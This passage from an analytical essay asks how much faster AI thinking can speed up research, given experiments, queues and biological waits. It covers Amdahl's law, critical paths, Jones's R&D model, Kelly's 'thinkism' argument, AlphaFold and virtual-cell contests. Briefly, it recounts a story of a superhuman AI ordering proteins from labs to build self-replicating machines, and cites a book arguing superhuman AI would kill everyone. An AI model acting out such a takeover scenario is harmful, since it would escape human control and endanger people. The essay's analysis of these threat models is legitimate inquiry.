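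Growing up depends partly on biology and partly on experience. Some children enter puberty very early, but this doesn't make them adults sooner in any useful sense. Doctors often treat it with drugs that delay puberty, partly because early puberty can leave children shorter as adults. The law sets the age of legal adulthood, and changing a legal age doesn't change how fast people mature. Austria, for example, lowered its voting age from 18 to 16 in 2007. Most parents would refuse a treatment that shortened childhood, because they value childhood for its own sake.

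Trust takes time because people have to see how someone behaves, but they can shorten part of that time by spending more hours together each week. Jeffrey Hall, who studies communication at the University of Kansas, surveyed people who had recently moved or started university. He estimated that acquaintances need about 50 hours together to become casual friends and more than 200 to become close ones. At three hours a week, 200 hours takes well over a year, while flatmates who spend five hours a day together reach it in about six weeks. The figures rely on people's recollections, and friends may spend more time together because they already like each other.

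People can't learn from a few hours together how someone behaves over years, or when keeping a promise goes against that person's interests. They often get around this with contracts, deposits and references, which let strangers do business on the day they meet. A reference lets a new employer rely on someone else's years of experience with a person, but those years still had to pass. These substitutes work better when people are lending money than when they are choosing who will raise their children.

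### Can't people just change the rules?

Someone could object that rules and habits aren't inherent limits, since people made them and can change them. No law of nature requires three years in oak. According to Hansard, when an MP worried in 1915 that the rule would hurt the rum trade, Lloyd George promised to reconsider it if stocks proved too low. Producers have since changed other parts of the whisky rules. The Scotch Whisky Association says an amendment allows distillers to use casks that previously held a wider range of drinks.

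The objection is correct, but a distiller who fills a cask in October 2026 still can't sell the contents as Scotch until October 2029, and better chemistry won't bring that date forward. A faster thinker could make a better case for changing the law, but ministers and producers would have to want the change, and firms that own old stock or market their whisky as traditional have good reason to oppose it. The three-year rule has lasted for more than a century, although its original justification was weak even in 1915.

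How long a rule that sets a waiting time lasts depends on who wants to keep it. Banks and brokers had reasons to want faster share trading because they carry the risk that the other side fails to pay. Whisky producers mostly want to keep the wait. The Business Times' *English whisky gets a boost from the UK* reports that English whisky has just gained its own protected status. Its rules allow casks made of wood other than oak and let distillers do the brewing elsewhere. The Scotch Whisky Association complained that this set a lower standard, but whisky made in England must still mature for at least three years.

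## How much faster does a project become when only the thinking speeds up?

Three years of aging in an oak cask takes hardly any thinking, but most projects mix thinking with other work. A formula from computing gives a first estimate of how much time these projects save when only the thinking speeds up.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 20 are thinking. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, those 20 days become two and the project takes 82 days, so it is 1.22 times as fast. If the thinking becomes instant, the project still takes 80 days. In general, if thinking takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the project takes (1 − p) + p/s of its old length:

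speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s gets, p/s can't fall below zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument about computers with many processors. Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary programs were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. He thought a specialised computer might halve this share but would be very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would then limit a computer to five to seven times its original speed, however many processors it had. His paper contains no equations, but people now call the formula Amdahl's law.

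| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Amodei's range for AI speed is 10 to 100 times human speed. Going from the bottom of that range to the top only slightly shortens a project that is half thinking, but greatly shortens one that is 99% thinking.

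In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman gives an example from biomedical research in which reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take 5% of a project's time. Doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by slightly less than 5%. Much of the remaining time is spent waiting, including 12 to 18 months for money from a successful grant application. Some mice also have to grow old before they show the disease that researchers want to study.

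Some mathematics is near the bottom of the table. One long-standing problem asks how many points a network can have if each point connects to only a few others and any point can reach any other in a few steps. Mathematicians keep a list of the largest known networks for 126 versions of the problem. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) counts 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, across 80 of the 126 versions. Computers can propose and check the networks, so nothing has to wait for a laboratory. The list's history is incomplete, and DeBardeleben doesn't claim that AI caused the increase.

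Even mathematics sometimes depends on how fast people can read. DeBardeleben also describes 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, in which an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Computers can check the proofs written in a formal language, but mathematicians still have to review the others.

### The critical path

The share p in Amdahl's formula must be a share of elapsed time, which can be very different from a share of the work. The table gives an invented plan for a mouse study.

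| Step | Can start after | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the experiment | (first step) | 4 |
| Breed the mice | Planning | 12 |
| Write the analysis software | Planning | 8 |
| Treat the mice | Breeding | 6 |
| Analyse the results | Treatment and software | 2 |

The steps add up to 32 weeks, but the study takes only 24, because someone can write the software while the mice breed. Those 24 weeks are the length of the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Here, those steps are planning, breeding, treatment and analysis. Engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand developed the critical path method in the late 1950s, and construction companies still use it.

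If AI writes the software in four days instead of eight weeks, the study still takes 24 weeks, because even at the slower pace the software would have been ready ten weeks before anyone needed it.

If AI makes all the thinking ten times faster, planning and analysis shrink from six weeks to about four days. The study then takes 18.6 weeks instead of 24, which is 1.29 times as fast. Amdahl's formula gives this speed-up when applied to thinking's share of the critical path, which is six of the 24 weeks. Applying it to thinking's share of the total work, 14 of 32 weeks, gives 1.65, which is too high because the other eight weeks of thinking are not on the critical path.

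The critical path can also change. Suppose the laboratory buys its mice and they arrive in a week. Breeding and treatment now take seven weeks instead of 18, so the software, which takes eight weeks, is on the critical path and the study takes 14 weeks. Thinking ten times faster would then cut the study to 7.6 weeks, a speed-up of 1.84, which is more than the same AI would achieve if the laboratory still had to breed its mice.

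Often researchers can't draw up the whole plan in advance, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. The total time is then:

time = number of rounds × (thinking per round + process time per round)

A project with ten rounds, each consisting of a week of thinking and five weeks of growing cells, takes 60 weeks. Instant thinking would cut this to 50 weeks. Reducing the number of rounds to five would cut it to 30 weeks even at the original thinking speed, but that requires choosing better experiments.

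### A three-year biomedical project

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues applied similar arithmetic to a whole research project. To estimate how much AI might speed up physical and cognitive tasks, they collected 20 acceleration factors from 16 recent publications. Most were either below 3 or much higher, above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones. They used a factor of 2 for current AI. For a future AI that does expert research with little supervision, they used 25 for physical tasks and 100 for cognitive ones.

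The high speedup factors for thinking come from individual tasks. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles on scientific topics in eight minutes each, while human editors report spending 10 to 40 hours on an article. Another AI system took five minutes to do a genetic analysis for which two university facilities allow 10 to 12 hours.

Many of the speedup factors for physical work measure throughput more than latency. A robot that handled 16 samples in parallel did 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. A person would need about half a day for each, or 344 days in all, so the robot was roughly 40 times faster. But if it ran its 43 batches one after another, each batch took about four and a half hours, which is no quicker than a person doing one experiment. The robot was faster overall because it ran samples side by side and worked day and night. This helps a chemist who has 688 experiments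 ready to run, but not one who needs the first result before choosing the second experiment. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for clearer reporting.

Their formula for the length of a project is:

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

They apply it to an invented 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. Thinking takes 24 months and laboratory work takes 12, including three months of biological processes that nobody can speed up. The middle column of the table gives their results.

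| What speeds up | Months | Months if 6 of the 24 thinking months are really queueing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 36 |
| Thinking and laboratory work, 2 times | 19.5 | 22.5 |
| Laboratory work only, 25 times | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Thinking only, 100 times | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Thinking 100 times, laboratory work 25 times | 3.6 | 9.5 |

Faster thinking alone makes the project about three times as fast, and speeding up the laboratory work as well makes it ten times as fast. The biology still takes three months, so its share of the project's time grows from 8% to 83%.

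The last column adjusts the figures from Hebenstreit and colleagues, who classify everything except running the experiment as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication. But most of the time in both is spent waiting in queues. They cite averages of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval, and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spends only about six hours on a review in each round. Six hours is about 0.2% of 17 weeks, so a reviewer who thought 100 times faster but was just as busy would hardly shorten the process. Ethics approval and peer review together take roughly six to eight months. If six of those months stay as they are, fast thinking alone makes the project twice as fast instead of three times as fast.

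AI could still remove much of this wait, because a journal could run a new copy of an AI reviewer whenever a manuscript arrived. The reviewer would save time mainly by being available, so a slow one would do nearly as well as a fast one. Journals and ethics committees would first have to agree to rely on AI review.

The team also ignores idle periods and overlap between tasks, on the grounds that these errors partly cancel out. This seems reasonable for the original 36 months but not for the shortened project. Waiting two months for a colleague to return from leave would hardly affect a three-year project, but it would lengthen a 3.6-month project by more than half.

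Hebenstreit and colleagues then asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare the estimates with a project each had led and published in a leading journal. These projects had taken an average of 72 months, twice as long as the invented one, and 73% of that time was spent on cognitive tasks. Most of the researchers doubted the estimates for the core scientific work. All seven who answered thought a factor of 100 too high for designing experiments, and seven of eight thought it too high for generating hypotheses. Seven of eight also thought a factor of 25 too high for running experiments. Half found a factor of 100 plausible for preparing manuscripts, and four of seven found it plausible for ethics approval.

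One researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a definite amount of time. But eight researchers are too few to represent biomedical research, and the team had chosen people who had written successful papers. The researchers had also seen the published acceleration factors before they answered, which may have influenced them.

Blekhman's 5% and the 67% in the invented project differ because they measure different things. Blekhman counts only reading and generating hypotheses, while Hebenstreit and colleagues include data analysis, writing and publication. AI already helps with analysis and writing, so 5% is too low for the share of a project that AI could speed up. The 67% is too high unless the institutions that handle approval and publication also speed up.

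Faster thinking can even lengthen the queue of work waiting to be checked. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) warns that AI can produce more candidate chip designs than engineers and testing software can check. Fewer changes may pass every check even as the number of designs rises.

A standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and varying processing times, shows how sharply waits can grow:

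average time at the machine = processing time / (1 − share of the time the machine is busy)

If a microscope needs an average of one hour per sample and is busy half the time, each sample takes an average of two hours, including the wait. At 90% busy the average is 10 hours, and at 95% it is 20. If researchers think slightly faster and send 6% more samples to a microscope that is already 90% busy, they could therefore double the average time each sample takes.

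### When saved money buys more research

People can also use faster thinking to do more instead of finishing sooner. Liang mentions a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's law called Gustafson's law, which assumes that people with more processors tackle bigger problems in the same time. A biologist who thinks faster but must still wait a year for mice to age could analyse far more data in that year and publish a better paper on the same date.

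Cheaper thinking also saves money, which researchers can spend on the work that remains. The economist Benjamin Jones includes this effect in his model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), where he divides research into many tasks and calculates how much progress a fixed budget can buy. The answer depends on the share of tasks that machines do (γ), how productive the machines are, and how strong the bottlenecks are (θ).

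The bottleneck parameter θ is always negative in his model, so no amount of one task can fully replace another. If θ is only slightly below zero, doing a lot of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. If it is extremely negative, progress depends entirely on whichever task gets done least.

Let m be the cost of a given amount of machine work and h the cost of the same amount of human work. Jones's equation 8 then implies:

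progress per dollar ∝ 1 / [γ m^b + (1 − γ) h^b]^(1/b), where b = |θ| / (1 + |θ|)

Suppose that machines and people cost the same at first, so m = h and the bracket equals h^b. If machines then become infinitely productive, m falls to zero and the bracket shrinks to (1 − γ)h^b. Progress per dollar therefore rises by a factor of:

(1 − γ)^−(1 + 1/|θ|)

With half the tasks done by machines and θ = −1, this comes to 4, while Amdahl's law gives only 2 for a project that is half thinking. The extra factor comes from being able to move money between tasks. For example, a laboratory with $100,000 might start by spending half on machine tasks and half on human ones. When machine work becomes free, it can spend the whole $100,000 on people and get twice as much human work done. The unlimited machine work also makes each hour of human work more productive, which doubles progress again when θ = −1.

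| Share of tasks done by machines | θ = −0.5 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 | Absolute bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 10 |

When bottlenecks become absolute, every project needs a fixed amount of each task. The second gain then disappears, and the ceiling falls to the figure given by Amdahl's law. If half of the tasks become free, each project costs half as much, so the same budget pays for twice as many projects.

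Amdahl's twofold limit also appears when θ = −1 if nobody reallocates the budget. Jones (2026) gives this simpler version in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed. When θ = −1, progress follows the harmonic average of how well researchers do each task. The harmonic average of one and infinity is two, so unlimited improvement at one of two equally weighted tasks only doubles progress.

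The value of θ is uncertain. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it was negative in every one, with a median of about −1. But they compared research teams with different members, and AI may not have the same effect as a better colleague.

The factor of 4 also assumes that spending on machines starts out equal to spending on people, but labour makes up about two-thirds of research spending. Jones calculates that if the other third went on machine tasks and those became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, because the rest need things like telescopes and buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

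Larger gains require machines to take over more of the work people now do. In the same example, even infinitely productive machines would have to take over about half of the human tasks to make progress ten times as fast. If they took over a quarter, progress could be at most four times as fast.

Jones's figures measure progress per dollar, which is closer to throughput than to latency. A laboratory that saves half its budget can afford twice as many mouse experiments, and if the experiments are independent, it will learn about twice as much each year. But each mouse still takes as long to age, so if every experiment depends on the result of the last, extra money doesn't bring the final answer any sooner. Four times as much progress per dollar could mean finishing four projects in the time one would have taken.

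Money may not buy more experiments. DeBardeleben notes that particle accelerators have limited hours and telescopes have full schedules. Jones assumes that prices stay the same, which is reasonable if one laboratory gets better AI. But if all laboratories get it at once, they may spend their savings competing for the same few microscopes and technicians, and much of the money would go to higher prices until suppliers could expand.

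### What hurrying costs

When money can shorten a wait, each further week saved usually costs more. Project planners describe this with a *time-cost curve*. They work out what it would cost to save a week on each step of the critical path, and pay for the cheapest week first. Once that step can't get any shorter, they move on to a more expensive one. When two paths are equally long, they have to shorten both to finish any earlier. Putting everyone on overtime instead spends money on steps that weren't causing the delay.

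Suppose a laboratory wants to find which of 1,000 doses is the lowest that stops a slow-growing bacterium, and already knows that the highest one works. Each test takes two weeks and shows whether the dose tested is high enough.

| Doses tested in each round | Rounds | Total tests | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 6 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 4 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 2 |

Saving the first 14 weeks requires 17 extra tests, and saving the last two weeks requires 937 more. Choosing the doses takes almost no thought, so AI wouldn't change the figures in the table. A robot that made each test cheaper could make the faster schedules affordable, but no schedule takes less than two weeks.

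Keeping queues short also costs money, because equipment that is always available has to be idle some of the time. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that announced a laboratory that can test an AI's drug design and return experimental data in 24 hours. The company built its own facility for testing drugs in mice, got its procedures approved in advance and put veterinarians on standby. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. Capable spent much of its effort removing waits unrelated to thinking.

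Adding people can make a project slower. Brooks made his remark about pregnancy while explaining why extra programmers often fail to rescue a late project. *Brooks's law* is his claim, which he admitted was a gross simplification, that they make it later still. Newcomers have to learn about the project from people who would otherwise be working on it, and a larger team spends more time communicating. Liang notes that this communication overhead grows with the square of the number of people. Doubling a team from five people to ten raises the number of pairs who might need to talk from 10 to 45.

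Suppose that four programmers have three months of work left. Their manager adds two more, who take two months to learn the project and occupy two of the original four during that time. After two months the team has done 4 of the 12 person-months of work. All six people then need another month and a third to do the rest, so the project finishes ten days later than it would have without the newcomers. If the team had had ten months of work left when the newcomers arrived, they would have saved two months.

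AI probably weakens one part of Brooks's law. Hebenstreit and colleagues point out that teams can use AI systems immediately, without the long introduction that new team members need. Copies of an AI that has already read the project's files don't each need two months of a programmer's help. But if they all need decisions from the same person, adding more copies will mostly lengthen the wait for those decisions.

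Companies face a similar problem when they try to catch up with a rival. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, argue that companies have to build up some of their most important resources, such as a reputation for reliability, over time and can't simply buy them. Rivals who try to build the same thing quickly spend more, or get less for the same money, which Dierickx and Cool call *time compression diseconomies*.

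BINUS's *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage (Part 2)* connects this to the idea from investment theory that the yearly cost of expanding rises more than proportionally with speed. Suppose, for example, the yearly cost rises with the square of the speed. A company that takes ten years to build up its expertise at $1 million a year spends $10 million. Doing it in five years means going twice as fast, at $4 million a year, for a total of $20 million. Doing it in one year would cost $100 million. If the yearly cost rose only in proportion to the speed, the total would be $10 million in all three cases.

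Almeida Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018), in *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, use a simulation to illustrate three influences on these costs: productivity, cycle time and limits on absorption. AI could raise productivity, but it doesn't shorten a cycle spent waiting for customers to find out whether a product lasts. Absorption is how much new knowledge or equipment an organisation can take in at once, and it may become a more serious limit as AI produces more to absorb. In the survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues, all eight researchers expected the scientific community's ability to assimilate new tools to limit how far AI speeds up research. Two called this limit moderate, four major and two crucial.

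## Can better thinking replace waiting?

Amdahl's law and the critical path describe projects whose steps are fixed. Better thinking can also find a way to skip a slow step, as the scientists at Chorleywood did with bread. People disagree about how many waits a very capable AI could skip this way, and the answer greatly affects how quickly it could change the world.

### Kelly's argument and the reply

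Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued around the end of 2008 that better thinking could skip very few waits. *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, uses its title to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. It responds to a story in which a superhuman AI learns to design proteins within hours and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later, the AI has the parts for a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones.

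Kelly's argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can find out how a living thing works just by reading the existing research and thinking about it. That takes experiments.
2. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because cells run at their own pace.
3. A computer simulation of a cell can run fast, but researchers have to check it against real cells, at the pace of real cells.

He concludes that a superhuman AI would not make instant discoveries, even in its first year, but he expects it to speed up science, perhaps a lot.

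The premises rule out a cure for ageing on the AI's second day, but they don't rule out much within a year. A discovery that needs three rounds of month-long experiments easily fits into a year. The conclusion depends on how many rounds are needed and how long each one takes, and Kelly doesn't estimate either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, answer this kind of argument on their book's website. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* accepts that very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. But it argues that they could often avoid or shorten the wait:

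- Data that people already have may contain the answer.
- There may be a faster test that is about as reliable.
- Many rough tests run side by side may be as good as one slow, careful test.
- One complicated experiment may answer many questions, if someone can untangle the results.
- An engineer who doesn't know which of several answers is true can build something that works in every case.

### Einstein and the eclipse

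The website's main example of using old data is general relativity. Einstein's theory predicts that the Sun's gravity bends starlight passing its edge by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), twice what Newton's theory suggests. In 1919, astronomers could see stars that close to the Sun only during a total eclipse. Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson organised expeditions to photograph the eclipse of 29 May from Brazil and from Príncipe, an island off West Africa. The best Brazilian photographs gave 1.98 arcseconds, and those from Príncipe gave 1.61. A third set gave about 0.9, close to Newton's figure, but the images were blurred and Dyson set them aside.

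According to If Anyone Builds It, Einstein's theory waited eight years for the eclipse test, but the wait did not delay real progress because good evidence already existed. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, a discrepancy the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier noticed in 1859. In November 1915, Einstein showed that his equations gave the right figure without adjustment. Anyone who understood the calculation had strong reason to believe the theory before the eclipse.

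The eight years presumably start in 1911, when Einstein first asked astronomers to measure the bending. His theory was unfinished then, and he predicted only half the correct amount. German astronomers travelled to Crimea for an eclipse in 1914, but war broke out and the Russians arrested them. If they had measured the bending, they would probably have found that Einstein was wrong. Instead he corrected the prediction himself in 1915, without any eclipse data. So thinking did replace a wait here, although Einstein took four years to correct his first answer.

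Le Verrier's career shows that an explanation can fit old data and still be wrong. In 1846 he explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of where he told them to look. He later explained Mercury's orbit in the same way. That explanation also fitted his data, but astronomers spent decades looking for a planet, called Vulcan, that doesn't exist.

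Physics was unusually well suited to this kind of success. The theory consists of a few equations with nothing to adjust, so a single matching number was strong evidence. The planets move through almost empty space, where few other forces affect them. Astronomers also had excellent records, and Le Verrier used observations of Mercury going back to 1697. Einstein didn't have to wait for new measurements partly because other people had already spent more than a century making them.

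Biologists are in a much worse position. McCarty notes that even *E. coli* has about 4,400 protein-coding genes, and that hundreds of its genes have unknown functions. Researchers who put a plant gene into the bacterium usually can't predict whether it will make a working protein. When researchers deleted a gene called Akt1 from mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth, while the rest seemed entirely normal. Organisms have so many interacting parts that many wrong theories can fit the same data.

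*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that breakthroughs may need less data than people assume. It cites an experiment in which about half the participants recognised Napoleon from a 6-by-7-pixel portrait containing about 168 bits of information. But those participants had already seen many pictures of Napoleon, and someone who had never seen one could not have worked out what he looked like from 168 bits.

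### Quicker, rougher and broader tests

A faster test for tuberculosis has removed the wait for a diagnosis for most patients. Growing the bacteria from a patient's sample takes two to six weeks, because they divide only about once a day. Since 2010, clinics have had a machine that detects the bacteria's DNA and gives a result in about two hours. It finds roughly 85% of the cases that growing the bacteria would find. It also picks up DNA from dead bacteria, so doctors can't rely on it to tell whether treatment is working.

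If Anyone Builds It gives the Human Genome Project as an example of people finding faster methods as they worked. The project did most of its sequencing in its last two years, with better equipment, and finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. It saved only 13% of the planned time because the researchers first had to spend years developing the methods. Later projects benefited far more. According to McCarty, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021.

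Rough tests can replace a careful one if their errors are independent. Suppose a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time. If a laboratory runs it 25 times and goes with the majority, it will be right about 98% of the time. But if all 25 tests use mouse cells, and human cells respond differently, they may all give the same wrong answer, and running more of them would only make researchers more confident in it.

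Biologists already use single experiments to answer many questions. In a method called Perturb-seq, they turn down one gene in each cell, mix the cells together, and read each cell's gene activity along with a label showing which gene was turned down. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes a dataset covering 300 genes and about 300,000 cells. If each gene needed its own two-week experiment, testing them one after another would take more than 11 years, while testing them together takes about as long as one experiment.

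Even this method can't cover every combination of genes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes roughly 200 million pairs. At 1,000 cells per pair, testing them all would take 200 billion cells.

Doctors often start treatment before they know what is causing an illness. When they suspect bacterial meningitis, they give antibiotics that kill most of the likely bacteria, without waiting a day or more for the laboratory to grow bacteria from a sample. This saves lives, but some patients get drugs they didn't need, which helps resistant bacteria spread. Doctors can treat this early only because one treatment works against many of the likely causes.

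The website uses GPS satellites as its example. The test satellite launched in 1977 had a clock with a relativity correction that engineers could switch on, although the website describes two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The engineers ran the clock uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained 38 millionths of a second a day, almost exactly as relativity predicts, and then switched the correction on. The design let them launch before settling the question, but they still had to wait for the test in orbit.

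### 1,024 candidates and ten steps

Suppose a chemist has 1,024 candidate drugs and each test takes two weeks. Testing them one at a time takes about 39 years, while testing them all at once takes two weeks. But a project with ten two-week steps that each depend on the previous one takes 20 weeks, however much equipment the chemist has.

| Project | Rounds, one test at a time | Rounds, unlimited equipment |
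|---|---|---|
| 1,024 independent candidates | 1,024 | 1 |
| Ten dependent steps, one test in each | 10 | 10 |
| Ten dependent steps, 1,024 candidates in each | 10,240 | 10 |

If each step needs only the *answer* to the one before, a laboratory can partly avoid the wait by testing for every possible answer in a single round. For ten steps with two possible answers each, this takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 tests. With ten possible answers at each step, it takes more than a billion. A better thinker who could narrow the ten possibilities to two at each step would make the single round practical, though the plan would fail if the right answer was among the eight they ruled out.

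Preparing in advance doesn't help when a step needs the physical product of the previous one. For example, researchers can't treat a mouse before it is born.

*Think Twice* describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. This increases throughput, but each test still takes as long. The essay also suggests making experiments smaller. For example, a physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. An object takes about 3.4 seconds to fall 56 metres but only 0.014 seconds to fall a millimetre, so the smaller experiment is faster. Shrinking an experiment doesn't make a cell divide faster, because the cell is already small and takes as long to divide in a tiny drop as in a flask.

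### Limited at first, less limited later

Amodei's position falls between Kelly's and the website's. He expects physical and social limits to heavily constrain intelligence in the short run. In the long run, he expects intelligence to get around many of them, for instance by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. It could also help build new instruments or improve the clinical trial system.

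He guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. A fixed delay explains why he treats these differently, even though 1,000 years in 10 and 100 years in one are both hundredfold speed-ups. If every discovery takes four rounds of year-long experiments, millions of AI systems working on separate discoveries at the same time might make thousands of discoveries in four years, but they would make none in the first year.

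This works only if most discoveries don't depend on one another, which Amodei thinks is probably true of the important tools and techniques in biology. He also thinks many of them could have come sooner. His example is the gene-editing method CRISPR, which is based on part of the bacterial immune system. He says people had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes.

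The example is weaker than it looks. Japanese researchers noticed the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for. Biologists linked them to immunity only around 2005, after they had sequenced enough viruses to see that bacteria were storing pieces of viral DNA. An experiment with yogurt bacteria confirmed this in 2007, and gene editing followed about five years later. Better thinking might have saved much of the five years after 2007, but probably not most of the 20 years before.

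Some waits would remain even if Amodei is right. He points out that researchers might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years but not yet be able to know they had.

### Predicted proteins

In the story Kelly mocked, an AI solved protein folding within hours. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since done something fairly close. In 2020 it predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold often predicts one in minutes, so it improves latency as well as throughput.

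AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had worked out over about half a century, so, as with Mercury, other people had already done the waiting. When DeepMind first applied AlphaFold to human proteins, its confidence scores rated the predictions as reliable for only about 58% of the amino acids. Knowing a protein's shape also doesn't tell us whether a drug that sticks to it will help a patient.

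AI can now also design some proteins. Aureka (2026) describes a contest in which 29 organisations had 14 days per task to design antibodies or predict which would work best. In the task that Aureka won, its best design bound its target about 2,000 times as tightly as the antibody it started from, according to the company's press release. Such an improvement normally takes several rounds of laboratory work. The organisers had given contestants data from the first of those rounds, and still made and tested all 511 antibodies to find out which worked.

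### Simulated cells

Engineers can train some robots entirely in simulation, which the website mentions as a case of thinking replacing tests. They know the equations for how a robot's legs move. Nobody knows the equations for a whole cell, so researchers train AI models on measurements of real cells and hope the models can predict new measurements. In Infobae's *Qué son las células virtuales y por qué generan optimismo* (2026), the computer scientist Eric Xing says he hopes doctors will eventually test drugs on a virtual copy of a patient's cell. The cancer biologist Andrea Califano warns that the field is full of exaggerated promises.

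Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, holds a yearly contest to measure progress. In 2025, contestants had to predict how turning down particular genes would change the activity of all the others in one type of stem cell. The models didn't consistently beat simple baselines, and almost all did worse than the baseline on one of the three measures. The scoring also had flaws. The blog post *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that contestants could sometimes outscore the best models by rescaling random data.

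The 2026 contest was harder because contestants had to make predictions for types of cell in which they had never seen a gene turned down, as Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains. Some human cells don't survive well enough outside the body for anyone to run the experiment, so an accurate model would be useful in its place.

The leading teams relied heavily on real experiments. According to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top five all started with measurements from other cells and adjusted them for the new cells. Public data from two other human cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 genes. The winner, Illumina, credits its own dataset covering more than 200 cell lines. Two independent researchers came second using data from 128 published studies.

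The table compares the models' predictions with experiments on the cells that Arc used for practice rounds.

| Measurement | Real cells | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| How similarly different cells respond to the same change (1 = identical) | 0.55 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Genes clearly affected by turning one down | 22 to 44 | About 500 for the winner, 122 to 136 for the third-placed team |

The models made different types of cell look too alike and predicted far too many effects. Averaging several models wouldn't fix this, because they share the same error. According to DeepTech, an adviser to Arc said the models don't yet add much beyond looking up the result from another type of cell. Turbine, a company that took part in the 2025 contest, is more positive about it in *How did we get a regression model to the top*. It says that with relevant data, a model can come close to the reliability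 of a repeated laboratory experiment for some effects.

Google DeepMind released the model CellGemma on 1 December 2026. According to MeteoWeb's *CellGemma di Google DeepMind* (2026), it captured 49% of the predictable signal, compared with 33% for a simple average and 31% for the best earlier model of its kind. These are the developer's own tests, but they suggest real progress, since earlier broad models had failed to beat the average.

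Google's *CellGemma* also describes a search for drugs that make tumour cells display more of a certain protein, so that engineered immune cells can recognise and kill them. The team ran over a million simulations, covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs, then tested the most promising drugs on thyroid cancer cells. Several worked, and after treatment with one, the immune cells destroyed tumour cells that they couldn't clear before.

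The simulations greatly increased throughput, since no ordinary laboratory could run a million such tests. Even a half-right model can help researchers decide which few to run. The researchers still had to do the final test in living cells, which they filmed for 48 hours. Kelly's third premise therefore holds for this project, but the delay it causes is short, whereas finding out whether the treatment helps patients would take years.

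Better models will probably need a lot more laboratory work. Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, says an accurate model of the cell requires "orders of magnitude more data" than exists, and it has begun a five-year effort to collect some of it. In October, Biohub and its partners announced investments of $1.8 billion (Biohub, *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data*, 2026). If the project succeeds, later researchers may be able to skip many experiments because others have already run so many.

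However, more data may not be enough. Noisy measurements limit how much a model can learn, according to Cellular Intelligence, a company whose co-founder helped lead a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels. Many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell. Researchers may first need better instruments, which someone has to invent and build.

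### Laboratories that run themselves

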